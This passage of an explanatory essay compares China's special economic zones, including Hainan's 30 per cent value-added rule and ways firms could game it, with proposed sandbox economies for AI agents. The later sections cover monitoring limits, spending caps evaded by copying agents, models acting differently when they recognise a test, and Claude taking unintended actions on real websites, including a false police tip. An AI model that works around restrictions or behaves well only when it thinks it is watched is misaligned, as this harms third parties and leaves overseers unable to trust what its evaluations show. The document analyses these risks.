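The study also finds that reforms with higher bottom-up scores did more for growth. Where a new reform reached 10 per cent of a province's people, a score one standard deviation higher went with 1.1 percentage points more growth in output per worker over three years. Most of the extra growth came from higher productivity, whereas centrally sponsored reforms worked mainly through investment. Wang points out that places that have fallen behind often catch up anyway. Chen and colleagues adjust for each province's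 income in 1978, which partly answers this objection.

Across all 25 reforms, the effect on productivity was less than a third as large in provinces that copied a reform as in those that pioneered it. Chen and colleagues suggest that places with the most to gain adopt a reform first, and that it suits later adopters less well. If so, early results will overstate the national gain even when the central government hasn't chosen the sites.

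More recent evidence also shows the importance of local conditions. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) traced new policy ideas through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that about 80 per cent of the ideas began locally. After the official who had created a policy left office, other places adopted it at a rate about 40 per cent lower, so policies spread partly because someone was promoting them. Central control has tightened since 2013, and industrial policies that came from the top were 18 to 22 per cent less well matched to local industry and investment. For example, some provinces with little wind built wind farms because Beijing had told them to.

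### Where Shenzhen fits

Shenzhen does not fit either pattern well. It was poor in 1979, unlike the sites Wang and Yang usually found. Like the other three original zones, it was far from Beijing, and Alder and colleagues think this was part of its appeal, because officials there faced less resistance from conservatives. But the central government approved the zone from the start and top leaders visited it, so it did not escape Beijing's attention. Chen and colleagues score the opening to foreign investment and special zones as more centrally sponsored than the average reform. They give labour contracts, which Shenzhen also tried early, a higher bottom-up score.

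Shenzhen had a favourable location, although its income in 1979 didn't reflect this. In 1984 the four original zones attracted 26 per cent of all foreign investment in China, and much of their advantage came from being close to Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. An inland city that copied Shenzhen's tax rate would still lack its location. Shenzhen also tried many rules at once, so no one could tell from its growth which of them mattered.

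Shenzhen's experience was better evidence that a reform was possible than of how well it would work elsewhere. A single auction was enough to show that a Chinese city could sell land-use rights and find buyers, but not how much money a remote county would raise in the same way.

The inland zones are a better guide to what the rest of China could expect. Alder and colleagues found that a zone raised output per head by almost the same percentage in inland cities as on the coast, so zones could work a long way from Hong Kong. But most of these inland cities were provincial capitals, with advantages that smaller towns lacked. The zones' effect on productivity there was also too small to distinguish from zero, which suggests that they raised output mainly by attracting investment.

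## Can a zone be opened only part of the way?

China is trying to open Hainan part of the way. The island, where the vehicle affair of 1984–85 took place, is slightly larger than Belgium and has about 10 million people. On 18 December 2025 the government made all of it a separate customs area. Foreign goods now enter Hainan more freely than they enter the rest of China, and customs officers check them again if they leave for the mainland.

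Officials call this opening up, which fairly describes the change at the first line. The second line became more important because the tariff gap across it grew. The share of tariff categories that can enter Hainan duty-free rose from 21 to 74 per cent, while mainland tariffs did not change. The second line is partly open to goods processed on the island, which enter the mainland free of tariff if the processing adds at least 30 per cent to the value of the materials.

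### What crosses freely and what doesn't

Eight ports handle trade with foreign countries, and goods leave for the mainland through ten second-line ports. Inside the island, a further boundary separates organisations that qualify to import zero-tariff goods from everyone else. More than 12,000 firms and other organisations had qualified by November 2026, Hainan Daily reported. They pay no tariff, value-added tax (VAT) or consumption tax on those goods, and can sell them to one another untaxed. If they pass the goods to an individual or to a firm that doesn't qualify, the taxes become due, according to China Briefing's *Hainan to Launch Independent Customs Operations Dec 18*.

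Travellers, their belongings and their vehicles remain under the existing rules, according to Qing in *China Aims to Make Hainan Even More of a Free Trade Port*, so a mainlander does not need anything like the old Shenzhen border pass to enter Hainan.

Bank accounts form the zone's boundary for money. Companies can use special accounts that make foreign payments easier, and 13 banks had opened more than 1,200 of them by mid-2026. *Hainan FTP delivers robust results of island-wide customs regime in H1* (Chen, 2026) reports that the accounts had handled over 600 billion yuan by the end of June, nearly half of it in the first six months of the new regime.

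Shoppers carry far more across the second line than Hainan's factories send under the 30 per cent rule. People leaving the island may buy up to 100,000 yuan of duty-free goods a year, under a scheme much older than the new customs regime. Haikou Customs recorded 33.45 billion yuan of duty-free sales over 4.88 million shopping trips in the year to October 2026. Residents who have left the island at least once that year can now buy some goods and take them home the same day, but they spent only 410 million yuan this way. A traveller who wants to take an item costing more than 50,000 yuan from the shop leaves a deposit equal to the tax, and gets the deposit back after customs officers at the airport check that the item is leaving.

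### The 30 per cent rule

Announcement No. 158 (2025) from China's customs administration gives the formula:

(selling price − imported materials − materials bought in China) ÷ (imported materials + materials bought in China) × 100% ≥ 30%

The selling price is what the firm charges its mainland customer. The cost of imported materials includes freight and insurance to the Chinese port, and materials bought in China count at their delivered price without VAT. The rest of the selling price, including wages, rent and profit, is value added. To pass the test, the product must sell for at least 1.3 times what its materials cost.

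Suppose the fan maker from the earlier example moves to Hainan. It still imports a $100 motor and sells the fan for $160, but now it buys the other parts on the mainland.

| | Fan that passes | Fan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Imported motor | $100 | $100 |
| Parts from the mainland | $20 | $30 |
| Selling price | $160 | $160 |
| Value added | $40 | $30 |
| Value added as a share of materials | 33.3% | 23.1% |
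| Tariff, if customs charges it on the motor alone | None | $30 |

The first fan escapes the tariff but not the checks, because VAT and any consumption tax are still due when it enters the mainland.

Firms owe the tariff on some products however much value they add. Shelling, relabelling, repackaging, diluting and simple cutting don't count as real processing, so a trader who imports 100 yuan of chestnuts, shells them and sells them for 140 yuan still owes the tariff, despite adding 40 per cent. A commentator for Chinese state television, quoted by Asia Times, nevertheless used imported chestnuts as an example of what the rule could do. The rule also excludes goods that China restricts with tariff quotas, anti-dumping duties or retaliatory tariffs, and the firm must belong to an industry the government wants to encourage on the island.

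A fixed threshold discourages firms just above it from cutting their prices. If the maker of the first fan cuts its price from $160 to $155, its value added falls to 29.2 per cent of the cost of materials and it owes $30. A change in the exchange rate can also push a firm below the threshold, because Haikou Customs converts the cost of imported materials at the rate on the day the firm declares the finished goods.

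### How a firm could game it

The selling price is the easiest number to manipulate. The maker of the second fan needs to charge $169 to pass. If it sells to a distributor it owns, it can raise its price by $9, and the distributor can charge shops the same as before. The group saves $30 in tariff. It also moves $9 of profit to Hainan, which saves another 90 cents because encouraged industries there pay 15 per cent income tax instead of the national 25 per cent.

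The firm could instead report that the motor cost $93, which also brings the fan just over the threshold. Customs officers everywhere look for undervalued imports, but here understating the cost by $7 gains the firm $30.

Another method depends on where the materials come from. The firm may leave certified Hainan-grown or Hainan-mined materials out of its costs, so they count as value added. One factory on the island makes rubber thread from a mixture of Southeast Asian and local latex. Suppose, with invented prices, that it buys 70 yuan of imported latex and 30 yuan of local latex, and sells the thread for 120 yuan. Only the imported latex counts as material, so the value added is 50 ÷ 70, or 71 per cent. If the "local" latex really came from Yunnan, on the mainland, the true figure is 20 ÷ 100, or 20 per cent, and the tariff was due on the thread.

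The Hainan provincial government anticipated this. Suppliers must register every batch, and a supplier that passes off mainland goods as local can lose its certification for a year. No supplier can sell more certified goods in a year than the capacity it declared, but a plantation that declared 100 tonnes and harvested 60 could add 40 tonnes of someone else's rubber without exceeding that limit.

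Firms calculate their own value added, and a customs computer issues a confirmation code if the figure reaches 30 per cent. To make false figures easier to find, Haikou Customs requires firms to link their business software to its own system and store the materials separately. Many must also install cameras that officers can watch. Officers then audit a selection of declarations. They can use the cameras to check whether a motor went into a fan, but the cameras don't help much in judging whether $169 was an honest price.

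### The first year's trade

Nearly all the figures come from Chinese customs or the provincial government, which has an interest in presenting the project as a success. All the figures start from 18 December 2025.

| Up to | Zero-tariff imports (million yuan) | Processed goods sold to the mainland (million yuan) | Tariff waived on processed goods (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2026 | 750 | 85.9 | – |
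| 31 May 2026 | 2,650 | 580 | 30.3 |
| 30 June 2026 | – | 680 | 39.5 |
| 30 September 2026 | 4,290 | 910 | 53.5 |

The January figures are from Xinhua's *China's Hainan reports surging imported zero-tariff goods* (2026), and the May figures are from its *Hainan FTP sees zero-tariff imports surge 120 pct* (2026). The newest figures come from an inspection by the national legislature, reported by Economic Information Daily.

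These are small amounts for a province with over 12,000 qualified importers. According to Xinhua's *China's Hainan FTP reports substantial tariff exemptions since special customs operations* (2026), there were only 186 zero-tariff transactions in roughly the first 100 days, or fewer than two a day. By the end of September, zero-tariff imports equalled about 3 per cent of the 138.6 billion yuan of foreign trade through the island's ports.

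Hainan's foreign trade grew by 49.8 per cent in the first three quarters of 2026, but trade through its own ports, counted from the launch, grew by only 9.2 per cent. The gap is probably because provincial trade statistics go by where a company is registered. A firm registered in Haikou adds to Hainan's total even if its cargo moves through Shanghai.

Sales under the 30 per cent rule have slowed since the island-wide launch, even though the new regime made the rule easier to meet. China first tried the rule in 2021 in a bonded port at Yangpu, in the north-west of the island, and later widened the trial. Sales over the five years to July 2026 came to 12.12 billion yuan, according to 海口网's *海南自贸港加工增值免关税政策实施5年内销货值超121亿元* (2026). That works out at about 215 million yuan a month before the launch and about 97 million a month since.

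Oilseeds may explain part of the fall. The chair of one oilseed processor told 环球时报 (Global Times) that the company had received nearly 300 million yuan in benefits from the policy since 2021. If that was all tariff relief, the company received about a third of the island's total by October 2025, so a change in its business could shift that total. China also put anti-dumping duties on Canadian rapeseed in August 2025, and goods under such duties don't qualify for the rule.

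The saving is modest for most manufacturers. The tariff waived since the launch comes to 5.9 per cent of the value of the goods sold, and observers quoted by Asia Times doubted that cheaper materials would cover the cost of moving a factory. Exporters in countries that have trade agreements with China may gain even less. New Zealand's foreign ministry notes in *Hainan free trade port established to attract foreign businesses to China* that about 98 per cent of the country's exports already enter the mainland tariff-free.

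Until November 2026, the rule covered goods a Hainan factory sold to the mainland but not goods it sold on the island. When the province extended it to local sales, the first firm to benefit was a drug maker, which saved 2,356 yuan on goods worth about 540,000 yuan. Firms also had trouble moving goods between the older bonded system and the new zero-tariff one, according to inspectors from the national legislature cited by People's Daily.

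### Is it leaking?

Within two weeks of the launch, commentators disagreed about the risk of smuggling. Yu Fenghui, an adjunct professor at a university in Wuhan, told Asia Times that the ten ports and their quick electronic inspections were a "firewall against arbitrage". Ngan Shun-kau, a Hong Kong commentator based in Canada, thought tighter controls would inevitably lead to more smuggling. Caixin Global's *Four Things to Know About Hainan’s New Free Trade Framework* (2026) lists smuggling among the risks.

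For industrial goods, the incentive to smuggle is much weaker than it was in the 1980s. The government waived 720 million yuan of tax on 4.29 billion yuan of zero-tariff imports, or about 17 per cent of their value. If all these imports would otherwise have been subject to 13 per cent VAT and no consumption tax, the average tariff was only about 3.4 per cent. A mainland manufacturer that declares its sales honestly can usually deduct the VAT it pays on imports from the VAT it owes on sales, so it has little to gain from smuggled materials.

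Luxury goods are more tempting to smuggle than plastic, because some also carry consumption tax and a watch is easier to hide. Usually, a trader recruits travellers, buys perfume or watches on their duty-free allowances and resells them on the mainland. Each purchase looks legal at the till, but travellers who take part can lose their allowance for three years, and customs can treat organised resale as smuggling.

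Officials publish duty-free sales every few weeks, but smuggling mostly becomes public one case at a time. In July 2026 the coast guard and police stopped a speedboat in the strait between Hainan and the mainland with more than 27,000 cartons of cigarettes, worth about 5.1 million yuan, according to 深圳新闻网's *海警联合公安查获走私香烟27000余条案值约510万元* (2026). But the boat was travelling along the strait from west to east, so the cigarettes may never have been in Hainan. The case is evidence of smuggling near the second line, but only weak evidence of leakage from the zone. Without totals for resale and seizures, nobody can tell from the sales figures how well the line is working.

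### A trial without a fence

The Shanghai Free Trade Zone, which opened on 29 September 2013, tested a rule that needed no second line. Until then, a foreign company needed government approval to invest in China, even in industries the state encouraged. For the zone, the city published a "negative list" of industries in which it restricted foreign investors. In any other industry, a foreign company only had to register its investment.

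The first list had 190 restrictions, many taken from existing national rules, so the zone initially changed the procedure more than what foreigners could own. The list fell to 139 entries in 2014. In 2015 a shared list of 122 entries covered Shanghai and three new free trade zones in Guangdong, Tianjin and Fujian. In October 2016 China replaced approval with registration nationwide for industries where it did not restrict foreign investors. In 2018 it issued a separate national negative list with 48 entries. The 2024 version has 29 entries.

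The original Shanghai zone had fences because the government assembled it from four existing bonded areas, but the negative list did not depend on them. In 2015 the government enlarged the zone to include Lujiazui, Shanghai's main financial district, which anyone can walk into. Foreign firms got the new procedure only if they were registered inside the zone.

The effects of a trial like this are hard to keep inside the zone. In 2014 China suspended a ban on game consoles for foreign companies that set up in the zone, and Microsoft used a joint venture there to sell its Xbox in other Chinese cities. The government lifted the ban nationwide the following year.

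The spread of Shanghai's list is also weaker evidence of a successful experiment than it seems. In July 2013, before the zone opened, China agreed to use a negative list in investment treaty talks with the United States. The zone let officials practice using a system they had reason to adopt anyway.

### Which differences need a border?

People outside a zone can get only some of its benefits without moving there. Anyone can use a duty-free motor once a lorry has delivered it, but a licence to run a foreign-owned hospital in Shanghai is no use to a hospital in Wuhan.

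| Difference between the zone and the rest of the country | Can the benefit leave the zone? | What keeps it in |
|---|---|---|
| Lower tariffs | Yes, in any lorry or suitcase | Customs checks or audited factory accounts |
| No licence needed to import certain goods | Yes, with the goods | Customs checks or tracking of each item |
| Easier foreign payments | Yes, by bank transfer | Separate bank accounts |
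| Lower company tax | Partly, if firms shift profits on paper | Tax audits |
| Freedom for foreigners to own a business | No, although its products can leave | The business register |

Only some changes to licensing rules therefore require extra supervision. Hainan has dropped import licences for 80 per cent of the categories of used machinery that needed them. A machine admitted this way could end up in a Guangdong factory, so the province supervises such goods separately after they arrive. A licence for a business at a fixed address needs no such precautions, and much of Hainan's special treatment is of this kind. The State Council has let the island depart from provisions of ten national regulations, and the province has passed 60 free trade port regulations of its own, according to Legal Daily.

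A government that keeps the border can reverse a partial opening quickly. Beijing could close the mainland market to Hainan's fans by raising the threshold from 30 to 60 per cent. The customs computer would stop issuing codes for them, and the inspectors would already be in place. Fans already sold would stay on the mainland, but no more would arrive untaxed. Firms that had built factories on the island because of the rule would oppose the change, and opposition would grow as more factories were built.

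Where there is no border, the government can change the rule for newcomers just as quickly. The Shanghai zone allowed wholly foreign-owned hospitals in 2013, but its 2015 list limited foreign investors to joint ventures again. The national legislature had suspended the old approval laws in the zone for three years and said they should apply again if the trial showed the change was unsuitable. But restoring a law doesn't remove a business that opened while it was suspended. The government would have to let the owners stay or force them to sell, and forced sales would frighten investors well beyond the zone.

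Opening a zone is harder to reverse once its border is gone. Beijing could still tighten foreign ownership rules in Shenzhen by changing a list, but it would have to rebuild the fence before it could give the old zone a different tariff from the rest of the city.

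## Would a successful sandbox for AI agents be opened on purpose?

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks, such as booking a hotel or negotiating a price, without a person approving each step. Agents increasingly deal with each other as well as with people, and some researchers want them to do this in a separate, closely watched market. If the market worked well, somebody would have to decide whether to open it to the rest of the economy.

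### A market for software

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Suppose two people want the same hotel room on the same night, and each sends an agent to get it. One agent gives up the room because its user cares less about being near the beach. In return, the other agent pays it in a currency made for agents, which the first agent can later spend on something its user wants more.

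Tomašev and colleagues classify these economies by origin and by boundary. A sandbox is intentional if someone builds it, for example to experiment safely, and emergent if it forms by itself as people adopt agents. Its boundary is permeable to the extent that events inside and outside can affect each other. An emergent sandbox with a fully permeable boundary amounts to agents taking part in the ordinary economy. The researchers expect something close to this unless people deliberately choose otherwise.

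One worry is that agents could trade too fast for people to intervene. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share-trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow, and prices collapsed. A similar crash among agents could spread to the human economy if the sandbox's boundary were permeable enough. A separate currency for agents might slow the spread, provided someone supervised its exchange for ordinary money.

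However, they write that "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". An export processing zone could do good business without selling a single fan at home because its first line was open to foreign buyers, but a sandbox has no foreign buyers. The hotel room is in the human economy, as is nearly everything else that gives the agents' trades value. A sandbox that does more than produce research results therefore has to be partly open from the first day.

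In *Distributional AGI Safety*, published three months later, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) proposed impermeable or semi-permeable agent markets as a safety measure. They worry that many limited agents might together do what no single agent can, perhaps without anyone noticing. In their design, agents get outside data only through approved gateways, and people check payments, code and messages before these take effect in the real world. Every channel that makes the market useful could also let something harmful out, a trade-off the paper calls "the leakage problem". The word is narrower in the history of zones, where leakage means only what the rules were meant to stop.

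Neither paper draws on special economic zones in its case for insulation. The closest precedent in either is high-speed share trading. The comparison with zones is still useful, although zones usually had looser rules than the rest of the country, and the sandbox may have stricter ones. The December design gives agents room to trade, but it also requires a registered identity, a permanent record of their decisions and, for risky tasks, a deposit that they lose if they misbehave. The sandbox would be stricter than its surroundings if agents elsewhere face none of these requirements.

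Opening the sandbox could mean removing its border, so that its agents can act freely outside. It could also mean extending its rules to the whole economy by requiring every agent to have an identity, a record and a deposit, which most firms would see as new regulation.

### Who could decide to open it?

Each zone had a government with the authority to open it. A company that runs a sandbox for its own agents has similar authority, and AI companies already decide when to release their models and to whom. OpenAI and Anthropic release some models to selected partners first and have slowed or paused other releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Both companies are still developing new models.

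A market that many companies share is harder to control. Tomašev and colleagues call permeability a collective property, because it results from human choices but no single actor controls it. Changing it requires solving a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves everyone worse off.

Suppose ten firms run agents in a shared sandbox. A firm that connects its agents directly to real bank accounts earns an extra $3 million a year, but adds $1 million to the expected losses of every firm, including itself. Each firm is therefore $2 million better off if it connects, whatever the others do. If all ten deliberately open their own parts of the sandbox this way, they produce a result that none of them chose, in which each firm gains $3 million but expects to lose $10 million.

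Zones had a milder version of this problem. Several local authorities were involved in the Hainan vehicle affair, but Beijing had power over all of them and could stop it. A national government could have similar power over the firms in its own territory if it passed the necessary laws, but no authority has that power over every firm in the world that might deploy an agent.

### Who would gain from opening it?

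Some people would want the sandbox to stay closed. The December paper proposes safety certificates that let certified agents charge more, so that firms that pay for safety checks can compete with firms that skip them. If this premium exceeded the cost of the checks, the difference would be an insider rent. Certified firms would then have a reason to lobby for harder entrance tests, and so might anyone who sold the tests.

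People outside the sandbox could also lose if it were opened. Workers whose jobs the agents could do would be in a similar position to the manufacturers Mauritius protected with tariffs. Customers with a cheap assistant might lose too, since more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users in early research cited by Tomašev and colleagues.

The pressure to open a sandbox would probably be stronger than in most zones, though. Dominican exporters prospered for decades without much access to Dominican customers, but a firm in a sandbox earns little until its agents can affect something outside it. The firm would therefore ask for more access as soon as the agents did well.

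A company with agents in the sandbox would probably want wider permissions only for those agents, much as factories in India's zones could seek better access to the domestic market only for themselves. It might support applying the sandbox's safety rules to everyone, because that would burden its rivals, but those rivals would resist. Judging by the history of special economic zones, the barrier around the sandbox is more likely to be removed than its rules are to be applied outside it.

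A successful trial would also lower estimates of how much harm opening the sandbox could do, as trials did for some of China's reforms. Much of the evidence would come from firms that want the sandbox opened.

### Would good behaviour inside continue outside?

Chinese officials tried harder during policy trials, and AI agents may also behave differently during a test.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examines their internal workings during automated safety audits. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a concrete choice. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 36 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's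 behaviour. The direction of the change matters as well as its size, since a model might be more careful because it thinks someone is watching or more reckless because it thinks nothing is real.

The best reply is that researchers can run the same agent twice, once where the task looks like a test and once where it looks like ordinary work, which nobody could do with Shenzhen. The difference in results would measure the extra effort the agent makes when a task looks like a test, whereas economists studying China's trials had to infer extra effort from county budgets. But the comparison works only if the imitation of ordinary work is convincing, and that gets harder as models get better at recognising tests.

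Even if agents behave identically in both settings, the test they pass could be a poor one. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) points out that when developers call a model safer than the last one, they mean it did better on a set of evaluations somebody built. Researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game.

A small sandbox may also miss problems that appear only at scale. A flash crash comes from many programs reacting to one another, so a hundred agents bidding for hotel rooms without trouble may reveal little about how ten million would behave. Shenzhen's single land auction had the same limitation.

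As in China's trials, a bad result would be more informative than a good one. If agents fixed prices or crashed the market in a small, closely supervised sandbox, there would be little reason to expect better from them outside. That is a good reason to have a sandbox even if its successes are hard to interpret.

### Widening permissions one test at a time

Hainan lets goods cross its border tariff-free if they pass a numerical test. In *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy*, Baxi (2026), an independent researcher, proposes a similar arrangement for AI agents, letting them do more and put more money at risk as they pass harder tests. The five levels below are Baxi's, but the scores and dollar limits are invented.

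| Level | What the agent may do | Lowest score allowed on any test | Budget limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small tasks approved in advance | 0.20 | $100 |
| 2 | Contracts with verified objectives | 0.40 | $1,000 |
| 3 | Contracts it arranges itself | 0.60 | $10,000 |
| 4 | Creating other agents and delegating to them | 0.80 | $100,000 |
| 5 | Modifying itself and adding abilities | 0.95 | $1,000,000 |

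Three tests measure whether the agent keeps to its instructions, resists made-up information, and changes its position when it meets a good ethical objection. The lowest score decides the agent's level, because Baxi does not want excellent knowledge to make up for ignoring instructions. An agent that scores 0.90, 0.85 and 0.65 therefore gets level 3.

Certificates also lose value with time. If scores shrink by 5 per cent a month, the 0.65 is worth about 0.62 after one month and 0.59 after two, and the agent drops to level 2 unless it passes again. After 23 months without a new test it has no permissions left. Random checks can demote it sooner. (Baxi describes this decay as slow at first and then accelerating, but the exponential formula in the paper does the opposite.)

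Any change to an agent's software cancels its certificate, so an agent that used its level 5 permission to modify itself would have to retake the tests before continuing. An agent also can't pass its permissions to a weaker one, because every agent in a chain of delegation needs its own certificate for the task.

This is closer to Poland's reform, with its separate application for each investment, than to China's. Baxi's scheme opens the economy to one agent at a time, and no one ever declares the trial over and lets everyone in. Someone still has to set the passing scores and budget limits, and lowering every passing score by 0.20 would be a large opening even if no one called it one.

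Baxi offers a proof that an agent's financial exposure, defined as the penalties written into its current contracts, can never exceed the limit for its level. The proof therefore covers what the agent might owe its customers, but not harm to people who have no contract with it.

The tests provide weaker support than the proof. Baxi designed all three and argues that they capture something ordinary measures of AI ability miss. One piece of evidence is that scores on the test for made-up information had almost no correlation with model size. But that result comes from only nine models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.

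The scheme also covers only tasks whose results a computer can check. This excludes open-ended research and most strategic decisions, which may be where firms would most like to use agents. Hainan's 30 per cent rule similarly favours things that are easy to calculate.

### Speed, copies and firms that stay out

AI agents are harder to check than the buses Shenzhen's guards could stop, because an agent can make thousands of decisions before a person has read the first one. Tomašev and colleagues, whose design relies on human checks, concede that these may become impractical at that volume and that a very capable system might manipulate the people doing the checking.

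They also propose automatic circuit breakers. These would monitor warning signs, such as a sudden jump in the number of transactions, then raise the cost of trading, slow particular agents down or halt all but essential activity until someone has worked out what happened. A circuit breaker can react as fast as the agents, but it responds only to the dangers its designers thought to measure.

A spending limit is simpler and doesn't depend on recognising the danger. Suppose a faulty agent buys a $5 item 1,000 times a second. If a supervisor takes a minute to notice, the agent will have spent $300,000. A $10,000 limit would stop it after two seconds.

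But copying software costs almost nothing, so the firm could run 100 copies of the agent, each with its own limit, and lose $1 million. The audits that customs officers rely on when there is no fence would also miss an agent copied out of a sandbox, because the original would still be there and nothing would be missing from the accounts.

The December paper proposes tying every agent, including agents created by other agents, to a legal owner through a registered cryptographic identity. The authorities could then apply one spending limit to all of an owner's agents together. A copy outside the sandbox could still run, but a bank or hotel could refuse to deal with it unless it had a valid identity. A thief might copy the secret key along with the program, though an owner who is liable for whatever the key signs has a strong reason to guard it. Mauritius controlled its exporters in a similar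 way, without a fence.

The hardest objection to answer is that firms don't need a sandbox. A fan maker who wanted duty-free motors had to join a zone or some other customs scheme, but a firm that wants to deploy an agent can often do so without a sandbox. By staying out of a strict one, it also avoids the cost and delay of the safety checks. The market inside the sandbox might then work very well while most agents operated outside it.

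Certificates that let an agent charge a higher price are also meant to solve this. They should work when an agent's mistakes harm its customers, who will then pay more for a safe one. They work less well when the mistakes harm strangers, or when nobody can estimate the risk in advance, a problem that Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge.

Control over access is a better reply. China accepted new trade rules in 2001 partly because other countries controlled entry to the markets it wanted. If banks and payment networks dealt only with registered agents, a firm whose agents needed to pay for things would have to register them. The collective action problem would remain, since banks would have to agree to this or a government would have to require it, but fewer parties would need to cooperate. Agents that do harm without spending money could still operate unregistered.

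### Anthropic closes a connection

Anthropic reversed an opening of its own in October 2026. It had been running some evaluations of Claude with live internet access, which made the tests more realistic. A review that began in July found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Anthropic described the cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) and judged that they had minimal real-world effect.

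In one case, on 18 July, a small Claude model was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. It sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them more than eleven weeks later. A spending limit would not have stopped the model, since sending a tip is free.

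Anthropic had already cut internet access for some of its riskiest cybersecurity tests. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that it then did the same for all internal evaluations, until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring would stop such behaviour. In many of the cases, the company had given Claude an ambiguous or impossible task. Most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls persistence, in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. Smugglers crossed zone borders because goods were worth more on the other side, whereas Claude seems to have crossed this one because it couldn't finish its task otherwise.

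Beijing also tightened its controls after the Hainan vehicle affair, but only once the island had spent a great deal of foreign currency, whereas Anthropic acted after incidents that did little damage. Anthropic's decision was also easier to carry out because it owned the evaluations and no outside firm had built a business on them. It could disconnect them without asking anyone, and it did not have to disconnect the agents its customers were using.

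Even a single company can't be sure where the border of its sandbox is. Axios describes an earlier incident in which an outside organisation misconfigured a test environment, and a model had internet access it wasn't supposed to have.

Anthropic requires evidence that its safeguards work before it will restore the connection. While the connection is off, the company has to gather much of that evidence on imitation websites, where Claude may be able to tell that it is being tested.
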